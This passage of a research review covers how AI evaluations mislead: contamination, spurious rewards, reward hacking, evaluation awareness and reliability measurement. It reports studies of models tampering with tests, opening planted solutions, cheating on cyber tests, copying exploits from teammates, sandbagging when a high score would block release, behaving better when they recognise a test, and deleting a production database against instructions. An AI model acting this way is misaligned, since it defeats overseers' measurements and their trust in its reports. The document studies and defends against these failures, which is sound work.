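| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The four substitute rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Random rewards also did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and made some of them worse.

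Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 21.6 points.

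The researchers suggested that the clipping rule in the training updates strengthened the model's habits. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out. But clipping, with the usual limit of 20%, blocks further increases once the probability has risen by a fifth, and further decreases once it has fallen by a fifth. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can't reach, so clipping never blocks increases. It does block further decreases once the probability falls to 68%. Over many updates, the model therefore becomes more likely to do what it already usually does.

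When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance. The habit of answering with code was only part of the explanation, because rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score just as much when the reward excluded answers with code.

### Had the model seen the answers?

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the model had seen the test. They showed models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models could complete the rest word for word.

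| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, which would be hard to do without having seen the problems before. Its failure on the two newest sets is further evidence of contamination.

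Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

The leak is well established, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that it caused the gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Wu and colleagues' account of clipping suggests another reason for the result. Random rewards strengthen tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability, and in the ten-step calculations the typical probability was only about 50%. By that reasoning, random rewards could also help on new problems if the model already assigns a high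 probability to the right steps.

Part of the gain may not have come from learning, because almost any training will seem to work if the starting score is measured too low. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model did much better without its official chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to that level. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the starting model's score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

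### Later evidence on random rewards

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenged both explanations. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, and found that random rewards also produced gains in Llama and QwQ models. In their view, a strong model benefits because few of its answers are wrong, so random rewards do little damage. Their experiments don't rule out contamination, because they relied mainly on MATH-500 and QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

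The best evidence against a pure contamination account comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Mao and colleagues used computer-generated problems and two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from just before midtraining and one from shortly after it began. Each checkpoint generated a set of attempts, and both checkpoints were then trained on both sets. Each set's random rewards were the same for both checkpoints. They repeated each combination of checkpoint and set 16 times.

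| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical attempts and rewards, so something it learned in midtraining must have mattered. It can't have memorised the answers, because the problems were newly generated. But midtraining added data focused on particular tasks, so practice on similar problems could explain the difference.

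The best scores are much less impressive than they look. In the second row, the 16 runs gained a total of 72 points, 66.5 of which came from a single run. The other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. Identifying the 80% run also requires an answer key, so the selection uses information about correct answers even though the rewards contain none. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence, because a single run can't account for it.

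*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Lambert, one of the *Spurious Rewards* researchers, says in his lecture that only contamination can explain the gains. That claim is too strong given the OLMo 2 results. In the revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping and the models' existing behaviors, and add that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability.

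Whichever explanation is right, a team testing a new reward should also train a model with random rewards. If the new reward adds 25 points on MATH-500 and random rewards add 21, about 4 of the points come from the information in the new reward. Shao and colleagues also recommend repeating the experiment on other model families. In their tests, two published methods that had worked well on Qwen models often brought no gain on other families.

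### Held-out suites

A held-out suite corrects for selection because nobody used its scores to choose anything. If one of 20 checkpoints scored highest by luck, that luck won't carry over to different questions. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks while developing the base model: MMLU Pro for knowledge, DeepMind Math, LBPP for code and BigBenchHard for reasoning. They didn't run any of these on the base models until release.

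The separation applied only to the base model. BigBenchHard is also one of the sixteen evals in the post-training suite, where the team used it to compare datasets and checkpoints. It can therefore help show whether the base model was overfitted, but not whether the reasoning model was. The unseen test for the reasoning model was IFBench.

A held-out suite can easily stop being an independent check. If a team runs it on 20 finalists and releases the one with the highest score, that score is as inflated as any other score used for selection. The suite also has to be large. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error on 2,500 questions is 1 point, which is still too large to detect an overstatement of 1.9 points reliably. Test questions can also leak into the training data, which is why the Olmo 3 team needed the overlap search as well.

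Outsiders can check much of this for Olmo 3 because the team released its training data, checkpoints and the settings of its search tool. Closed laboratories publish none of these, nor a list of the benchmarks they held out. Rivals can sometimes find memorised answers, as OpenAI did by questioning Claude and Gemini. Selection is harder to detect because outsiders can't tell from a released model how many other checkpoints the company rejected or which evals it used to choose. They can instead test the model on problems written after its release, which the company can't have used for training or selection.

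## Models that exploit the grader or recognise the test

Even on a new problem, a model can get a good score for the wrong reason. It may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. In a test of behaviour, it may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets two conditions for reward hacking: the developers or users didn't intend the action, and the grader scores it highly. The login repair shows how reward hacking differs from other ways a score can mislead.

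| What happens in the login task | What it is |
|---|---|
| The agent forgets to handle missing passwords and fails the tests | Honest error |
| The agent closes the hole in a way that the tests don't accept | Valid solution that the task's author didn't foresee |
| The agent recalls the published fix from its training data and passes | Contamination |
| The agent changes the tests so that they always pass | Reward hacking |

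In the flight booking that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy. This was an unforeseen solution, and the grader failed it, so the model didn't gain a point. Whether to call it a solution or a hack still depends on whose intentions count. If the grader had checked only whether the customer got a suitable flight, the same booking would have passed, and the airline could reasonably have called it a hack.

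A model can also look up the answer during a test. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), classed this as cheating and called it "solution contamination". The evaluator can see and prevent it because it happens during the trial, unlike a leak into the training data.

These definitions don't require the model to know that it is breaking a rule. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, argues that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whatever the model understood. The model's understanding matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model. METR asked OpenAI's o3, after it had planned an exploit, whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no all ten times (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

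### Why reinforcement learning encourages it

Reinforcement learning strengthens any exploit that passes a faulty grader, especially on tasks the model can't yet solve. Suppose one of eight attempts at the login task exploits the tests. If four others are real repairs, all five get an advantage of +0.375. If the other seven fail, the exploit gets +0.875 and is the only behaviour the update reinforces.

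The flaw can also be in the reward model, which scores answers during training. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their answers, which spread the habit further.

An eval gives the model no reward, so, as METR points out, a model that exploits one probably learned to do so on similar tasks in training.

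Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for this link by comparing four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight settings, the exploit rate rose by between 32% and 170% of its starting value, depending on the model. The smallest rise was in Olmo 3, whose starting model had already been trained on the outputs of other reasoning models. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

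*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base model. V3, which relies mainly on fine-tuning, used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, used them in 13.9%.

Some of these differences may reflect ability, because a weak model may not get far enough in a task to exploit it. Reinforcement learning doesn't make exploits inevitable. Thaman found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, Sonnet's exploit rate was 1.8% and Opus's was 1.2%. Those increases are too small to be significant on their own, but all 13 models in the study had higher rates on the harder versions.

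### How often models exploit evals

Published rates of cheating range from less than 1% to 100%, largely because researchers count different things. METR reviewed o3's runs on two of its own task sets. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for cheats that had produced a passing result. Thaman recorded shortcuts on long data and programming tasks that could also be solved honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the solution and tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder on the agent's computer and recorded whether the agent opened them.

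*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts both successful and unsuccessful attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests. AISI ran 475 trials with each of five models, and every model tried to cheat in at least some of them, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4.

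| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Reward hacking by o3 on HCAST, a set of software tasks | 0.7% |
| METR | The same on RE-Bench, research tasks where o3 could see the grading code | More than 43 times as high |
| Hamin and Edelman | Successful cheats on SWE-bench Verified | At least 0.1% by looking up newer code and 0.2% by disabling checks |
| Hamin and Edelman | Successful cheats on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench | At least 4.8% |
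| AISI | Attempts by GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| Thaman | Exploits by 13 models | 0 to 13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues | Opening the planted files without a warning, five models | 22.7 to 47.7% |

The same model can cheat at very different rates on different benchmarks. Roth and colleagues tested four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, so neither rate is a good measure of its general tendency to cheat.

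The planted-folder rates also include some fairly innocent behaviour. Roth and colleagues say the folder contains a note telling agents not to explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes what the files are for, so an agent without a warning broke no explicit rule by looking. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

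Frequent cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent harness, and the measured time horizon depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

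| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts runs that exploit the grader as failures. This is the right penalty, but it may underestimate a model that could also have solved the task without the exploit. Leaving these runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

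### How one cheat spreads to other agents

Agents that work together can pick up an exploit from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

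Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, even though the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the prompt, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. A developer can encourage exploits just by describing the grader in the prompt.

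Catching a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Since no honest solution could pass, agents could learn a working method even from a rejected cheat. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 among 84 agents. When the record listed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

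Models differed widely. A single accepted cheat raised the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. The experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, but they show that testing agents one at a time can miss a problem that appears in teams. Developers also have another reason to delete leftover files between trials, since an agent may copy an exploit from an earlier attempt.

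### Defences against exploits

The best-supported defence is to keep the grader and its files out of the agent's reach. Thaman compared an ordinary setup, where the grading script sat in the agent's workspace, to a hardened one that protected the grading files, hid unnecessary files and checked each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Stricter protection of the grader reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

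Limiting internet access also helps. NIST cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. Open access can harm outsiders too. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. A test on a closed network would have been safer but covered a narrower range of abilities.

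Warnings take less work but are less dependable. Roth and colleagues compared a series of prompts, each revealing more about the planted folder than the last. The table shows how often agents opened the files.

| Model | No warning | Warned that a shortcut may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
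| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic, because evaluators can't name a flaw they haven't found. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose slightly, which could be due to chance. In METR's earlier test of o3, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

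Hidden tests can reveal exploits that visible tests miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature. Hidden tests combined those features, as a user would. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but Claude Code's score was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. One agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

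Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent can build features that work separately but fail together without exploiting the tests. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures were ordinary mistakes. Still, the gap measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work. Vaid recommends that shared systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't test this recommendation.

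Someone also has to read transcripts to tell an exploit from a mistake. METR chose which runs to read in two ways: by looking for unusually high scores and by asking another model to flag suspicious behaviour. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two cases, the model found two more, and the score check found one more.

An agent's own account of its behaviour is weaker evidence. When AISI asked models about their cheating, less than half of the answers described it as wrong, and the models' reasoning often hadn't mentioned it. In Thaman's study, 28% of exploits had no stated rationale.

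Punishing a model for every exploit that a monitor catches can teach it to hide exploits. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find flaws in the grader and then fixing those flaws.

### How models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, therefore used three measures on transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also checked whether the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and whether the model considered how someone might grade or monitor it.

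| Source of transcripts | Separate copy says it is a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

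According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected tests 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. The wiki also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because its awareness of being tested was so strong.

Awareness of being tested weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. A model that recognises a maths exam still has to solve the problems, but one that recognises an honesty test can pass by being honest only during the test. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment that suppressed this awareness by altering a model's internal activity. The share of cases in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. This suggests that awareness had been improving the results, although such alterations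 can have other side effects.

Tests of skill can understate a model's ability when the model has a reason to do badly. In one scenario, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its release. The final version of o3 deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of trials, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026.

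### Awareness or a reaction to unrealistic tasks

Some apparent awareness may be a reaction to an artificial task. An AIME problem, for example, is easy to recognise as an exam question. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on clues like this, or on a request for a file called solution.py. It was also answering a direct question, so its near-perfect scores don't show that the original model was thinking about tests. An implausible scenario could also make a model behave worse. METR suggests that a model may treat a task as a game where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

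Models can become more aware of being tested during training even when the tests stay the same, and unrealistic tasks can't explain that increase. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, which didn't include any alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI also compared the scenario in which a high score would block release with an equally artificial one in which a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first, so the model seems to have responded to the incentives as well as to the style of the task.

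Training a model to behave well doesn't necessarily remove this reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that some alignment training had at least doubled o3's evaluation awareness. In another OpenAI test, which gave the model a chance to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of reinforcement learning and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or just stopped writing these thoughts down.

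### Evals built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the clues by building evals from real ChatGPT conversations whose users had allowed this use. They removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 rarely recognised these replays as tests. The separate copy called 5.1% of them tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

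Developers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real use. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13.

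It was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's was about as accurate overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product.

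Agents are harder to test this way because their work depends on files and online services that change. The researchers had another model imitate the results of tool calls in coding sessions. At first, a model judge mistook the imitation for the real session in only 11.6% of comparisons. When the imitating model had access to the original transcript, the code, past tool results and read-only services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

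Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new ability, and rare failures may never appear in them. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Developers therefore need artificial tests for rare and severe failures, even though models can often recognise that they are being tested.

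## Why benchmark scores and real-world reliability come apart

Suppose a customer service agent scores 90% on an eval with no leaked answers and no exploits. The company that built it still doesn't know whether the agent will serve nine out of ten real customers properly, because that depends on the test's construct validity and the agent's reliability.

A test has construct validity if it measures what its developers say it measures. A test of bug fixing lacks construct validity if an agent can pass without fixing the bug. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from its average success rate. An agent that fixes a bug in one run and fails on the same bug in the next is unreliable, even if the test is valid.

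Engineers who build aircraft and power stations define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. The definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and known operating conditions. But agents face requests and web pages that nobody listed in advance, and people may disagree about whether an agent has failed if it gets the right result by breaking a rule.

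### Five assumptions behind a score

To get from "this agent scores 90%" to "we can trust it with the work", a company has to assume that:

1. The eval's tasks resemble the real ones and come in similar proportions.
2. The grader checks everything that matters to the people who will use the work.
3. The agent will have the same harness and conditions in use as in the test.
4. The company can tolerate the failures that remain.
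5. The errors are independent, so that one doesn't make others more likely.

Benchmark tasks are often narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects. A high score is weaker evidence of how well a model will work on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

Changing the harness can change a model's score on the same tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in the benchmark's own harness. A company that relied on the Codex CLI score but built its product on the other harness would get a much worse agent than it expected.

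### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as a success if the project's tests pass. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes). Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

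Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the automated scores were still 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches broke other code or didn't fix the bug, which is a failure of construct validity however the benchmark is interpreted. Others had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which matters only if the score is taken as a measure of finished work.

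METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but this difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

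GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come closer to answering the maintainers' question because people judge the finished work. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. A model that wins half of these comparisons is about as good as the expert on those tasks, but the win rate doesn't show how bad the model's work is when it loses. METR suspects that people also draw overly strong conclusions from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis.

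The Remote Labor Index grades completed freelance projects by whether a client would accept them. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but even the newer Fable 5.2 reached only 41.3% on the index. The two benchmarks cover different work and use different graders, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of grading alone.

### Costly failures and long tasks

An average score counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks, one of which sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder while the other sometimes deletes documents from a shared drive. They also cite a real case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

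How much harm a failure does also depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but may be unacceptable if it issues refunds that no one checks.

Small error rates add up in long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one unrepaired error ruins the task. The chance of completing 100 steps is

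0.99^100 = 0.37

Agents can often notice and repair an error, for example when a program crashes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of success becomes (1 − 0.01(1 − r))^100.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent's ability to recover from errors can therefore matter as much as its error rate. A wrong refund is harder to fix than code that fails a test, so the same model may do much better at long coding tasks than at long customer service tasks.

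When errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs succeed than if the same number of errors occurred independently. If 5% of 100-step runs contain 20 errors each and the rest contain none, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 95% of runs succeed. Shared errors are a problem, however, when a company uses several agents to check one another. Three agents that are each right 90% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 97.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

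Showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, drawn from the kind of work the agent will do. Running 30 tasks 100 times each isn't enough, because those runs cover only 30 different situations.

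Even an agent that meets the standard will often fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, proving that an aircraft meets this target through testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

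### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering and turned them into 12 measures. The table gives a central formula for each dimension.

| Dimension | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task |
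| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How much harm do its violations cause? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

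Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. An overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety formula can also hide serious violations. It gives minor violations a weight of 0.25 and the most serious a weight of 1, so an agent with minor violations in 8% of tasks gets the same score, 0.98, as one with the most serious violations in 2%.

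The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web searches, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 contained errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, caused some tool calls to fail, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

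Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. The dimensions changed in different ways:

- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions still lowered some models' accuracy, especially on GAIA.
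- Stated confidence moved closer to the actual success rate, particularly in Claude models. But on GAIA the models didn't get better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some recent ones got worse.
- The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated on average without helping a company decide which tasks to send to a person. If an agent is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it is more likely to get wrong.

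### What the consistency score rewards

Oddly, the formula for outcome consistency gives an agent that always fails the same score as one that always succeeds, since (2 × 0 − 1)² and (2 × 1 − 1)² both equal 1. With five attempts, an agent that succeeds once gets 0.36, the same as one that succeeds four times. An agent with a 50% chance on every task gets (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0, which is reasonable.

Rabanser and colleagues did this deliberately to separate reliability from ability. A company that knows which tasks an agent always fails can give those tasks to someone else. But the formula doesn't fully separate the two. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, raising that chance from 10% to 50% lowers its consistency from 0.64 to 0, and raising it to 95% brings consistency back up to 0.81.

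Some of the flat trend could therefore come from weak early models that failed in the same way every time. The researchers give this as the likely reason some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks. The settings may also have favoured older models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so their answers were probably more random. Pass^k, the chance that every attempt succeeds, avoids the first problem because an agent that always fails scores zero.

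With only five attempts, the measured consistency score is also too high, by an average of 4p(1 − p)/5, where p is the agent's true chance of success on a task. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would score about 0.2 instead of 0. This error raises scores, so it doesn't explain why they were low.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, in response to the objection to this approach that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that the objection holds in the limit, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A company may want the same refund decision every time, but someone who asks for ideas usually wants different ones.

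### What a benchmark can show after saturation

Nadgir and colleagues kept CORE-Bench instead of replacing it with a harder benchmark, and used it to measure other things. In the hardest version, they found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve through shortcuts, such as reading the answer in an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these flaws. The corrected version has 39 tasks, including ten new ones.

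Correcting the tasks didn't make the benchmark harder for the best agents. In the benchmark's own harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and several GPT models scored 97.4%, with one failure each. By the formula for trials with no failures, even the perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.4% on similar tasks.

The scores mostly carried over to new fields. On 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, 12 Codex agents scored between 84.2% and 100%. This gives some support to the assumption that the tasks are representative, although with only 19 tasks, each one is worth more than 5 percentage points.

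Agents with similar accuracy differed in other ways:

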